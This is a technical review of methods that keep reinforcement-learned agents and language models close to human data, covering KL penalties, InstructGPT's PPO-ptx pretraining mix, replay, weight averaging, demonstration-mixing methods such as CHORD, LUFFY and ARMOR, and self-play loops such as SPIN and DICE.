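Jacob and colleagues prove that, in a two-player zero-sum game, anchored search ends up within a distance of optimal play that is proportional to λ. A strong anchor to weak human players could therefore weaken play in chess. In Diplomacy games with people, however, the more strongly anchored version of Diplodocus scored about as well as the other. But skill with human-like partners does not carry over to every group. A version of DNVI-NPU scored 36.3% against six SearchBots and 3.2% against six DORAs.

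Removing the anchor can also harm an agent's play with copies of itself, not just its cooperation with people. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (2025)* tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. A three-player agent trained without the penalty scored 6.93 with human-like partners and only 3.99 with copies of itself. The low self-play score suggests that training had failed more generally, so incompatible conventions can't be the whole explanation for the poor score with human-like partners.

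Driving experiments measure the trade-off more precisely. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers with a reward of +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, plus a KL penalty toward a policy fitted to 30 minutes of human driving. When the policy drove among replayed human drivers, the rate at which it caused collisions fell from 2.1% to 0.7%, but the rate at which it left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. The success rate stayed at about 97%. Most people would probably accept that trade-off, but the replayed cars followed recorded paths and could not react, so the test provides little evidence of how real drivers would respond to the policy.

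## Mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning

AlphaStar and Diplodocus stayed near human play through a policy fitted to human games. A language-model developer can also train directly on human text during RL. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, when they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. RL on human preferences had made the model better at following instructions but worse at reading comprehension and translation, a loss known as the alignment tax. To reduce this loss, they added gradients from GPT-3's pretraining data, mostly web text, to every RL update. They called the method PPO-ptx, after the RL algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and the pretraining mix.

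### The objective

PPO-ptx trains the policy π to maximise

E[ r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y) / ref(y) ) ] + γ · E[ ln π(z) ].

Here x is a prompt from an OpenAI customer, y is the policy's response, and r is the reward model's score. The log ratio is the usual KL penalty toward the SFT model, with β = 0.02. The added term uses z, a passage drawn at random from the pretraining data. The objective rises when the policy gives z a higher probability, and the coefficient γ controls by how much. Ouyang and colleagues set γ to 27.8. Setting it to zero gives ordinary PPO with a KL penalty.

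If D is the distribution of pretraining text, the new term equals γ times

E[ ln π(z) ] = Σ D(z) · ln D(z) − KL(D, π).

The sum does not depend on the policy, so maximising this expression minimises KL(D, π). This forward divergence penalises the policy for giving low probability to text that people write.

Suppose people follow a French phrase with a particular word 30% of the time, and RL has lowered the policy's probability for that word to 1%. The model converts a score for each token into a probability. Averaged over passages containing the phrase, the pretraining gradient raises the word's score in proportion to the difference, 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29, before multiplication by γ. This happens even if the policy never writes the word or receives a French prompt. The KL penalty would rarely affect such a word, since more than 96% of InstructGPT's fine-tuning data was in English.

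*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified version of this problem, with one probability peak for old behaviour and one for new. Mixing old samples into the training data stops fine-tuning from driving the old peak's weight to zero. Including a small share of old samples in each RL batch also helps once the policy rarely produces the old behaviour itself.

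### One update

A PPO-ptx batch goes through the following steps:

1. The policy answers 512 customer prompts.
2. A reward model with 6 billion parameters scores each response. The program subtracts the KL penalty, token by token.
3. The program splits the responses into eight groups of 64. For one group, it computes the PPO gradient, which makes a response more likely if it scored above the prediction of a separate value network and less likely if it scored below. PPO stops rewarding further change in a token's probability once it has moved by 20%.
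4. The program draws 512 pretraining passages, eight for each response in the group, computes the gradient of their log-probability, and multiplies it by 27.8.
5. It adds the two gradients together, and the optimiser changes the weights once. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat for the next group.

Every optimiser step therefore uses pretraining text as well as the reward. A full run covers 256,000 responses and about two million pretraining passages. With a limit of roughly 2,000 tokens each, the passages total at most about 4 billion tokens, a little over 1% of the 300 billion used to pretrain GPT-3.

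Ouyang and colleagues had already mixed 10% pretraining data into the supervised fine-tuning that produced the starting policy, because they found this helped the later RL.

### How much ability it recovered

The next table gives scores for models with 175 billion parameters when the prompt includes a few solved examples. SQuADv2 and DROP consist of questions about a passage, scored by word overlap with a reference answer. The translation score is BLEU, which measures phrase overlap. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text. The SFT model learned from human demonstrations without RL.

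| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing in pretraining text recovered all of the performance that PPO had lost on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of the losses on DROP and translation. On HellaSwag, the model trained with this mix did better than GPT-3, which makes sense because the added gradient trains it to continue ordinary text.

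PPO-ptx recovered less of the lost performance when the prompt contained no solved examples. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2. The SFT model scored only 15.8, although it matched GPT-3 when given examples. Much of this gap may therefore come from the form of the answers. DROP's reference answers are as short as "25 to 44", so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences loses marks even when it is right.

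The mix hardly changed how labellers rated the model's responses to customers, even though web text and helpful answers are quite different. Results on CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes, suggest how one policy can produce both. The test compares the probabilities a model gives to two sentences that mention different social groups. The score measures how evenly the model splits its preference, and an even split scores 1 bit. With no instruction before the sentences, GPT-3 scored 0.410, PPO 0.326 and PPO-ptx 0.413. The smaller PPO-ptx models matched GPT-3 just as closely. With an instruction to be respectful, PPO-ptx scored 0.243, closer to PPO's 0.270 than to GPT-3's 0.362. PPO-ptx therefore seems to have kept GPT-3's probabilities for plain text while responding to instructions much as PPO did.

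### Why a stronger KL penalty did not work

Ouyang and colleagues tried the simpler remedy of raising β on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with γ at zero and the original GPT-3 as the reference. Even at β = 2.0, a hundred times the default, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 did not fully recover, and the reward on held-out prompts fell sharply. Mixing in pretraining text restored both scores on this model at any γ of 20 or more.

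The sharp fall in reward suggests that the penalty kept the policy close to GPT-3 on the customers' prompts but not on other text.

This doesn't fit well with *RL's Razor* (2025), in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal concluded that divergence on the new task determines forgetting, whatever the training method. That relationship seems to have failed in the β experiment because training directly reduced the divergence.

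The KL penalty was still useful when pretraining text was mixed in. In PPO-ptx runs, human ratings were best with the KL coefficient β around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. The pretraining term does not directly stop the policy from exploiting the reward model on customers' prompts, because it is computed on other text.

### What the mix costs

Mixing in eight pretraining passages per response doubled the training time. With four, the policy's loss on pretraining text often rose during the run, which meant the policy was still drifting. With 32, preliminary human ratings were better, but training took several times as long. The largest PPO-ptx run used 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

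Raising γ also lowered the reward on held-out prompts, though human ratings barely changed. On prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3, the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than plain PPO. Mixing in pretraining text did make training more stable. Without it, every run on the two smaller models diverged at learning rates above about 8 × 10⁻⁶, while PPO-ptx was less sensitive to the learning rate.

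A more troubling drawback appears on TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to elicit common misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. The next table shows the share of answers that were both true and informative when the model received the questions in a plain question-and-answer format.

| Model size | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of PPO's gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
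| 1.3B | 19.3% | 52.4% | 28.5% | 72% |
| 6B | 18.6% | 57.4% | 46.4% | 28% |
| 175B | 25.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% | 13% |

The pretraining term rewards the policy for predicting what people write, including the misconceptions they repeat on the web. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that mixing in pretraining data may bring back undesirable behaviour found in that data. They suggest filtering it for toxic content, but filtering out falsehoods would be much harder.

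The effect depends on the prompt. When the prompt told the 175B models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, 49.4% of PPO-ptx's answers were both true and informative, compared with 38.2% of PPO's, because PPO too often declined to answer. When the prompt also used the question-and-answer format, PPO did better, with 58.8% to PPO-ptx's 31.5%.

Mixing in pretraining text also did not stop drift permanently. In 1.3B runs with three random seeds, the policy began RL with higher scores than GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2. By 512,000 responses, twice the normal training length, it had fallen slightly below GPT-3 on both. This mattered little for InstructGPT, since training the 1.3B model past 256,000 responses had not helped. It matters more for a self-training loop meant to run for many rounds, because a fixed pretraining coefficient γ may only slow the decline.

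### Larger models and other developers

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found no alignment tax in Anthropic's larger models, although they did not mix pretraining text into RL. Their small models did worse on ordinary tests after RL, but the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better when the prompt contained no solved examples and about as well as before when it did.

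Model size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and its scores still fell sharply. The type of test probably matters too. Bai and colleagues relied mostly on multiple-choice tests, where the model ranks fixed options. Ouyang and colleagues ran eight language tests with solved examples. On the five where the model writes its own answer, the 175B model lost between 7 and 18 points after plain PPO. On the three where it picks from a list, the worst loss was 3 points and one score rose by nearly 10. RL may have damaged how the model produces answers more than its knowledge of which answers are right.

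The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) found that, with Alibaba's reward model, the KL penalty alone was enough to prevent losses on common-sense and reading tests, but not on mathematics and code. Alibaba's developers also found that the pretraining gradient worked only with far more pretraining data than RL data. Too large a coefficient seriously interfered with learning from the reward, while too small a one hardly reduced the alignment tax. Their finding on reading comprehension is the opposite of OpenAI's, so a developer probably has to measure the tax on each new model before deciding whether mixing in pretraining text is worthwhile.

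### Replay compared with weight averaging

Replay means training again on stored examples alongside new data, and PPO-ptx is one form of it. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared replay with methods that need fewer resources. They used OpenLLaMA-3B, partly because its pretraining data is public. After fine-tuning the model on conversations, they repeatedly had it write 32 responses to each prompt, kept the one a reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the model on the kept responses. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily declined, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then fell.

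Weight averaging did best. It moves the trained weights part of the way back toward the starting model, as the last step of a WARP round does. Varying the proportions gives a range of models, from the starting model, with no reward gain and no forgetting, to the fully trained model, with the full amount of both. At a given reward, the averaged models usually kept more ability than models trained with early stopping, penalties on weight changes, distillation from the starting model, or weight updates restricted to low rank.

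Lin and colleagues tested replay by mixing randomly chosen pretraining text into the 400 million tokens of preference-training data, adding up to four times that amount. Replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common-sense reasoning and translation. They suggest that the replayed text was too small a share of the pretraining data to represent every ability. By their token counts, it was at most 1.6 billion of 1.2 trillion tokens, or about 0.13%. This plausibly explains the translation result, because a small random sample of a mostly English corpus contains little French paired with a translation. It is a less convincing explanation for common-sense reasoning, which almost any English text should exercise.

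A separate experiment tested the KL penalty, using PPO with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging gave a much better trade-off. With coefficients below 0.05, training collapsed before it reached its highest reward. Replay and the KL penalty were not compared directly, because the replay experiments used the best-of-32 responses instead of PPO. The replay experiments were also closer to supervised fine-tuning than to PPO-ptx, since the model with replay trained on responses collected during an earlier run.

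Averaging needs no pretraining data and takes place after training, so a developer can try many proportions without retraining the model. A version that uses separate proportions for the lower, middle and upper layers improved an already trained 7-billion-parameter chat model on every measure. The model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, and its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9.

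But averaging can only restore abilities that the earlier checkpoint still had. Fine-tuning on demonstrations had already damaged translation in the 175B SFT model, so averaging with that checkpoint wouldn't repair it, whereas pretraining text might. Lin and colleagues measured forgetting from the fine-tuned model onward, so their comparison doesn't measure whether replay repairs earlier damage. Replayed documents also stay the same over many rounds, while the previous round's weights drift.

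### Choosing what to replay

Replaying only some kinds of text may not protect a model's other abilities. *CFA* (2026) works out when it does. For small weight changes, the forgetting of an ability is at most κ times the rise in loss on the anchor data (the replayed text or other data used as an anchor), plus a small error. The coefficient κ is large if some weight changes harm the ability but barely affect the anchor loss, and at worst it is infinite. A weight change of size t can then cause forgetting proportional to t² while the anchor loss grows only in proportion to t³. Ignoring constants, a change of 0.1 would cause 0.01 of forgetting but add only 0.001 to the loss the developer sees.

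The theory supports using varied replay data rather than a large quantity of similar text. It is less reassuring about actual training, because the basic bound holds only near the starting weights, and *CFA* reports that RL runs leave that region early.

Many developers can't use a model's original pretraining text, because most companies that release a model's weights keep its training data private. For this reason, *Safe RLHF* (2023), a method that trains separate models of helpfulness and harm, computes the pretraining term on the Stanford Alpaca fine-tuning dataset instead. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) does the same. An OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's responses, so the term pulls the policy toward that model's style. Human demonstrations would be a better replacement where a developer has them.

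*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model learns new tasks through supervised training, samples from its earlier version can replace real pretraining data as replay. Anyone with the weights can therefore use replay. However, the replay term then minimises divergence from the earlier model's distribution instead of from human text, and any error or gap in that model's knowledge stays in the replay data. If a self-training loop drew new replay samples from its newest model in every round, it would lose its connection to the original data, just as it would if it kept replacing its reference model.

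### Kimi K2

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a pretraining-style term at a much larger scale in Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a self-training loop that formed part of the training. For creative writing and other tasks without a checkable answer, the model compared pairs of its own responses against written criteria, and these judgements supplied the reward. Moonshot kept updating the model's judging with results from tasks that had checkable answers.

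For each response, the RL loss was

( r − r̄ − τ · ln( π / π_old ) )²,

where r̄ is the average reward for the prompt, τ sets the strength of the restraint, and π_old is the recent version of the policy that wrote the response. The log ratio restrains each update, but since π_old moves along with the policy, the added PTX loss is the only part of the objective tied to fixed data.

Moonshot computed the PTX loss on "hand-selected, high-quality samples" to keep the model from forgetting valuable data and from overfitting to the limited set of RL tasks. Hand-selected samples are not necessarily human-written, and Moonshot built much of K2's tool-use training data from simulated users and tools, with a language model judging which examples to keep. In describing the loss, Moonshot does not say who wrote the samples, how many there were, or how heavily the loss was weighted.

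According to Moonshot, the loss substantially improved generalisation across a broader range of domains. Moonshot gives no scores with and without the loss, so K2 is good evidence that a leading developer found the method worth using in 2025, but weak evidence of how much it helps. For InstructGPT, OpenAI sampled pretraining text at random to preserve whatever GPT-3 could do, while Moonshot picked examples that it particularly wanted the model to retain. A curated set can leave out the misconceptions that hurt InstructGPT on TruthfulQA, but it also covers less of what the model knows.

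The largest developers publish little about their RL objectives, so it is hard to tell how common pretraining terms are now. Standard GRPO has no pretraining term, though some researchers add replay to it. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that, in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, GRPO with replay led to smaller lasting drops in performance on mathematics and coding problems than GRPO alone.

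## Mixing human demonstrations into reinforcement learning

Most pretraining text has little to do with the prompts a policy sees during RL. A demonstration is closer to the task because it responds to the same kind of prompt, whether a person or another model wrote it. Before InstructGPT, researchers mixed human examples with reward training in small agents that learn to communicate, because those agents otherwise soon stopped using ordinary language.

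### Agents that lose ordinary language

If two agents earn a reward only for completing a task together, nothing in the reward keeps their messages readable. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes several forms of the resulting language drift. Agents can drop grammar, turning "is it a cat?" into "is cat?". Words can change meaning, as when "an old teaching" comes to mean an old man. An agent can also agree to one trade and then make another.

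Lu and colleagues measured the drift in a translation game. A sender translates a French image caption into English, and a receiver translates the sender's English into German. Both agents first learn from human translations of talks. They then train together on a score that depends only on the German, so the English can turn into a private code as long as the receiver can decode it. Lu and colleagues passed gradients back through the English words instead of using RL, but the incentive is the same. Before joint training, the agents scored 29.4 BLEU for the English and 15.7 for the German.

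| Training | Change in German | Change in English |
|---|---|---|
| Sender frozen | +5.3 | none |
| Both agents trained, no remedy | +11.3 | −10.2 |
| Human translations added, α = 0.1 | +11.8 | still drifts |
| Human translations added, α = 1 | +11.7 | drift stops |
| Human translations added, α = 5 | +9.0 | drift stops |
| Seeded iterated learning | +12.6 | about none |

Freezing the sender protects the English but loses more than half of the possible gain. Another remedy is to continue training on the original human translations by adding their supervised loss, multiplied by α, to the task loss. Lu and colleagues see an inherent trade-off between preventing drift and improving the task score, but it was mild at first. Raising α from 0.1 to 1 stopped the drift and lowered the German score by only about 0.1 points.

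Their own method, seeded iterated learning, uses no human data after the initial training. Each round goes as follows:

1. Copy the current agent, the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher on the task for a short time.
3. Have the teacher translate a set of captions into English.
4. Train the student on those translations for a limited number of steps.

Limiting the student's training matters because a briefly trained student learns regular patterns more easily than odd ones. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. When Lu and colleagues stopped the procedure and continued with ordinary training, the English quickly got worse.

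A follow-up by the same group, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found a weakness in each method. Agents trained by seeded iterated learning gave real human translations a lower probability than agents trained with the mixed loss, which kept training on human data. But the mixed-loss agents suddenly lost their English after about 150,000 steps, and a larger α only delayed the collapse and lowered the German score. The gradients of the two losses had been roughly perpendicular, but at the point of collapse they began to point in opposite directions. This timing is consistent with the conflict causing the collapse but doesn't prove it. Lu and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the human data, which came from talks, and the task, which used captions.

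Combining the methods worked better than either alone. The teacher trained on the task and the human translations together, and the student only imitated the teacher. This gave the best English score, with no collapse late in training, and about the same German score. Putting human translations directly into the student's data was less stable and depended heavily on the proportions.

### Human examples first, and again later

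Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, tested whether human examples should come before or after self-play. In one game, a speaker describes an image in English and a listener picks it out from ten; the examples are human-written captions. In the other, the agents describe objects in an artificial language. In both games, using all the examples before any self-play worked best.

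A toy version with ten words and ten kinds of object shows why. If the agents first learn the correct meanings of four words, self-play can assign the remaining words to the remaining objects. If self-play comes first, the agents settle on an arbitrary code, and the examples then correct only four words, so two words can end up with the same meaning. Even agents that started from invented languages with exactly the right structure needed three times as many examples to reach 95% accuracy.

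In the image game, however, agents that trained first on human captions and then only on self-play did much worse with English than agents that alternated between the two. Each round of self-play usually lowered accuracy on human captions, but the next round of supervised training raised it by more than it had fallen. The exact schedule mattered little. Self-play still helped, since the alternating agents understood English captions better than agents trained only on the captions.

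### The combined loss and its conflict

For a language model, the general form is

L = L_RL + α · E[ −ln π(y\*) ],

where L_RL is the RL loss, y\* is a demonstrated response to a prompt, and α sets the weight of the demonstrations. PPO-ptx has the same form, with pretraining text in place of y\*.

Demonstrations are difficult to mix in because they are off-policy. If the policy gives a demonstrated token probability p, the supervised loss raises the token's logit with a gradient of magnitude 1 − p, which is 0.1 for a token at 0.9 and 0.999 for a token at 0.001. The least likely tokens therefore get the largest gradients, even if they differ from the model's own output only in style, and the resulting updates change weights that other abilities use.

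In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) show how much damage this can do even without RL. They trained two instruction-tuned models on mathematics solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Average mathematics scores rose from 38.0 to 48.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 20.1 to 36.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 73.9 to 54.4 for Qwen and from 78.1 to 33.5 for Llama. Adding a KL penalty with coefficient 0.5 hardly helped, leaving IFEval scores at 55.4 for Qwen and 34.2 for Llama.

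Clipping the updates, as PPO does, worked much better. Once a token's probability has risen 28% above its value in a recent snapshot of the policy, the token stops contributing to the update. With clipping, IFEval scores stayed at 73.0 for Qwen and 69.8 for Llama, while mathematics scores were only about one point lower than with ordinary SFT. But when Zhu and colleagues began with ordinary SFT and clipped only afterwards, IFEval scores fell to 55.1 and 33.1, which suggests that most of the damage happens early.

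### Weights that change over time or by token

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied the same conflict during RL in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote mathematics answers averaging 659 tokens, while their demonstrations, again from DeepSeek-R1, averaged 6,132. When they fine-tuned on the demonstrations alone, accuracy first fell, then rose above its starting level as the model adapted to the new style, and finally fell again as the model overfitted.

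CHORD minimises (1 − μ) · L_RL + μ · L_SFT. Ordinary SFT followed by RL is the special case where μ is 1 and then drops to 0. CHORD lowers μ gradually from 0.9 to 0.05 over 200 steps and holds it there. Keeping μ fixed did worse. Even a small fixed weight of 0.02 gave no significant improvement over RL alone, probably because the policy had to fit two different styles throughout.

A second version keeps μ at 0.1 and multiplies each demonstrated token's loss by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the policy assigns to that token. This weight is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1.

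| Training | AMC problems | 2024 competition | MMLU-Pro | Tokens per mathematics answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 11.7 | 24.7 | 659 |
| RL only | 52.1 | 13.2 | 45.8 | 1,423 |
| SFT, then RL | 58.4 | 17.1 | 51.3 | 4,830 |
| CHORD, falling μ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 43.3 | 6,081 |
| CHORD, per-token weights | 62.5 | 18.2 | 56.2 | 2,444 |

The falling μ improved the model's mathematics, but the model picked up R1's long-windedness and scored lower than RL alone on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The per-token weights avoided both problems. Zhang and colleagues also found that methods relying heavily on imitation could gain more from a weaker demonstrator with a style closer to the policy's. This could be a problem for human demonstrations, since a person's working may look less like a model's usual output than another model's does.

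### Importance ratios

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, a method that includes demonstrations in the RL update itself. For each problem, the policy generates seven solutions and LUFFY adds a correct one from DeepSeek-R1. As in GRPO, each solution's advantage, which determines how strongly the update reinforces it, depends on how far its reward is above the group's average. The demonstrations therefore have the most influence on problems the policy can't yet solve. If all seven of the policy's attempts fail, the average reward is 1/8 and the demonstration's advantage is +0.875, but if all seven succeed, every advantage is zero.

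In principle, an importance ratio corrects for off-policy data by dividing the policy's probability of each token, p, by the demonstrator's. Yan and colleagues set the demonstrator's probability to 1, because their demonstrator, R1, splits text into different tokens and computing its probabilities would take extra work. The ratio is then p, and the gradient on a token's score scales with p(1 − p), which is close to zero for tokens with low p. In their experiments, training reinforced the parts of R1's solutions that were already likely under the policy but not the rest, and the policy's outputs quickly lost variety. They therefore replaced p with p/(p + 0.1), which gives unlikely tokens more weight.

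The next table compares the resulting pushes, leaving out α, μ and the reward.

| Probability of the demonstrated token | Ordinary SFT | Ratio of p | LUFFY | CHORD, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.069 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

Both methods barely update the policy on tokens to which it assigns almost no probability. LUFFY makes its strongest updates on fairly unlikely tokens, and CHORD on somewhat more likely ones.

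### A correction to the comparisons

Across six mathematics tests, LUFFY scored an average of 6.4 points higher than earlier methods that used RL alone. Its advantage over SFT followed by RL disappeared when Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced the weak SFT results in the LUFFY paper and several later ones to software bugs. One bug made the optimiser ignore all but the first part of each batch, and another gave the wrong weight to examples of different lengths. Fixing both raised the SFT score from 48.3 to 54.0 on six tests.

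With correct software, SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0 on the mathematics tests with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with published figures of 50.1 for LUFFY and 53.2 for SRFT, which trains on the SFT and RL losses together in each batch. SRFT still scored higher on science and general knowledge, 62.5 to 59.9. With Llama 3.1 8B, SFT followed by RL scored 43.7 and the best mixed method scored 21.5, because a model with little mathematical training rarely solved problems early in RL and had little to learn from. Limozin and colleagues did not test CHORD, which starts from an instruction-tuned model instead of a base model, so its advantage may still hold.

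This seems to contradict the image game, where agents that stopped seeing human examples did much worse. The results probably differ because a mathematics reward directly measures the ability being trained, so RL can maintain it without further demonstrations. In the image game, the reward did not depend on whether the messages were good English. Human data is more likely to be needed throughout training when it preserves something the reward does not measure.

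LUFFY, SRFT and CHORD also provide little evidence about human anchors specifically, because a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the demonstrations for all three. The methods could also use human-written solutions, but the experiments did not test how well that would work or how much drift it would prevent.

### ARMOR

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use demonstrations purely for stability in *ARMOR*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. The reward on the training problems kept rising, but accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition peaked at step 140 and then fell, even though the reward came from an answer key. They went back to the best checkpoint, made it the reference, and continued training with a KL penalty of weight β. Values of β up to 0.1 only delayed the decline, and β = 1 stopped both the decline and any improvement. Raising β greatly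 reduced the reverse KL, which the penalty targets, but reduced the forward KL much less, because the policy was still dropping solutions that the reference would have given.

ARMOR removes the penalty and adds one correct solution from the reference model to every group of responses. It also changes the ratio that PPO-style methods clip, replacing π/π_old with

( απ + (1 − α)ref ) / ( απ_old + (1 − α)ref ),

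where α is now the policy's share of the mixture. Suppose α = 0.8, the clip allows a 20% rise, and a token has a probability of 0.01 under the old policy and 0.5 under the reference. Ordinary clipping stops rewarding an increase at 0.012. ARMOR allows the token to reach 0.037, so the policy can recover a lost habit faster.

After 200 more steps, the average mathematics score rose from 40.6 to 45.8. With Qwen3-8B-Base, it rose from 45.6 to 54.3 after 220 more steps. Scores on science and general knowledge also rose. Huang and colleagues chose checkpoints by their score on the 2024 competition, which biases those scores upward, but scores on the 2025 competition also rose, by 2.9 and 6.4 points. With another RL algorithm, QAE, the gains were smaller and general scores fell slightly, perhaps because QAE discards many samples, including some of the added solutions.

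The added solutions kept training stable. With the new ratio alone, accuracy rose above 40% on the 2024 competition and then collapsed. Training with only the added solutions was stable, but accuracy levelled off lower than with both.

The policy's own best checkpoint generated these solutions after RL had already changed it, so they didn't come from people or a stronger model. ARMOR worked better when the current policy periodically replaced that checkpoint. ARMOR is therefore good evidence that examples can preserve behaviour that a KL penalty fails to protect, but it doesn't anchor the policy to human text.

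### How much replay a batch needs

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* analyses replay in RL toward a target distribution that includes both old and new behaviour. If a batch happens to contain none of the old behaviour, the update proceeds as if only the new behaviour mattered.

The remedy is to draw each example from stored old data with probability λ and from the policy otherwise. To correct for the change, training multiplies each example's contribution by the importance weight

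w(y) = π(y) / ( (1 − λ)π(y) + λ · old(y) ),

where old(y) is the probability of y in the old data. The denominator is at least (1 − λ)π(y), so the weight can never exceed 1/(1 − λ). Importance weights usually have no such limit, and a few enormous ones can ruin an update.

For λ = 0.05, the limit is 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05. A batch of 64 then contains 3.2 replayed examples on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. Without replay, if the policy produced the old behaviour once in 1,000 responses, 94% of batches would not contain it.

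The weights also limit what this replay can do. In the same example, if old and new responses don't overlap, each old response gets a weight of only about 0.02. Old responses are about 51 times as common in the batch, but each counts about 1/51 as much, so the average update is the same as without replay. The old behaviour contributes a small amount to every update instead of a large amount to occasional ones. If the target gives the old behaviour no value, this replay won't preserve it.

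Supervised training has no such correction, so replay directly changes the result. In the theory, a policy trained on 5% old data produces the old behaviour 5% of the time, so a developer who wanted it 30% of the time would need 30% old data.

The weighted version is harder to apply to human demonstrations, because nobody knows the probability old(y) that people would write a given response. ARMOR avoids this problem because its examples come from a model whose probabilities are available. A developer could fit a model to the human examples and use that model's probabilities, or drop the weights and accept that training will push the model directly toward imitating the demonstrations, as the combined loss does.

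## Human examples inside self-rewarding and self-play loops

In most RL, the prompts come from outside the model, and often the grader does too. In self-rewarding and self-play loops, the model writes the prompts, grades the answers, or both, which gives errors more ways to compound. Developers can also use human examples in more places, such as the answers the model learns to prefer, part of the preference data in each round, or a guide for the model that writes the questions.

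### SPIN: human answers as the target

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which starts from prompts that have human answers. In each round, the model writes its own answer to every prompt, and a DPO-style loss trains it to prefer the human answer. The reference model is the model from the start of the round. SPIN needs no grader because it always treats the human answer as better, even when it is worse.

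Suppose people give response y with probability h(y), and the model gives it with probability πₜ(y) at the start of round t. If training reaches the optimum of the loss, the next model is

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · ( h(y) / πₜ(y) )^(1/β).

This is the reward-tilted reference again, with ln(h/πₜ) as the reward. Once the model's answers have the same distribution as the human answers, every ratio is 1 and the model stops changing. The same follows from the training pairs, because each pair is then equally likely to appear with its two answers swapped, so the updates cancel out.

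For example, suppose people give answer A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and the model starts at 50% each. At β = 2, A's share rises to 67%, 74% and 77% over three rounds and approaches 80%. At β = 1, it reaches 80% in one round. At β = 0.1, a common value for DPO, the ratio of human to model probability is raised to the tenth power and the optimum overshoots to nearly 100% A, so training has to stop well before reaching that optimum.

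The human data therefore limits how good the model can get. If a tenth of the human answers to a problem are wrong, SPIN trains the model toward getting it wrong a tenth of the time, whereas training against an answer key would keep reducing the errors. In the SPIN experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of standard tests rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds, with each round adding less than the one before. The shrinking gains are consistent with the model approaching that limit, but overfitting could also produce them. The target answers also weren't really human data, because they came from UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues that ChatGPT wrote.

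### DICE: replaying the first round's preference pairs

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, let the model judge its own answers but keep some of the original preference data in every round. Their method, DICE, starts from a model that has already been through DPO. Such a model contains a reward function, because the optimal policy under a KL penalty determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. The implicit reward for a response is

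β · ln( π(y) / ref(y) ),

which measures how much training has raised the response's probability. If DPO made one answer 20 times as likely and another half as likely, their rewards at β = 0.1 are 0.30 and −0.07, so the model prefers the first.

Each round of DICE goes as follows:

1. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. A program scores them by implicit reward minus a penalty for length. The best and worst form a preference pair.
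3. Half of the training data comes from these new pairs and half from the original preference data.
4. DPO trains the model for 300 steps, with the model from the start of the round as the reference.

The reference model changes every round, as it presumably did in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding experiments, so only the replayed pairs tie the later rounds to fixed data.

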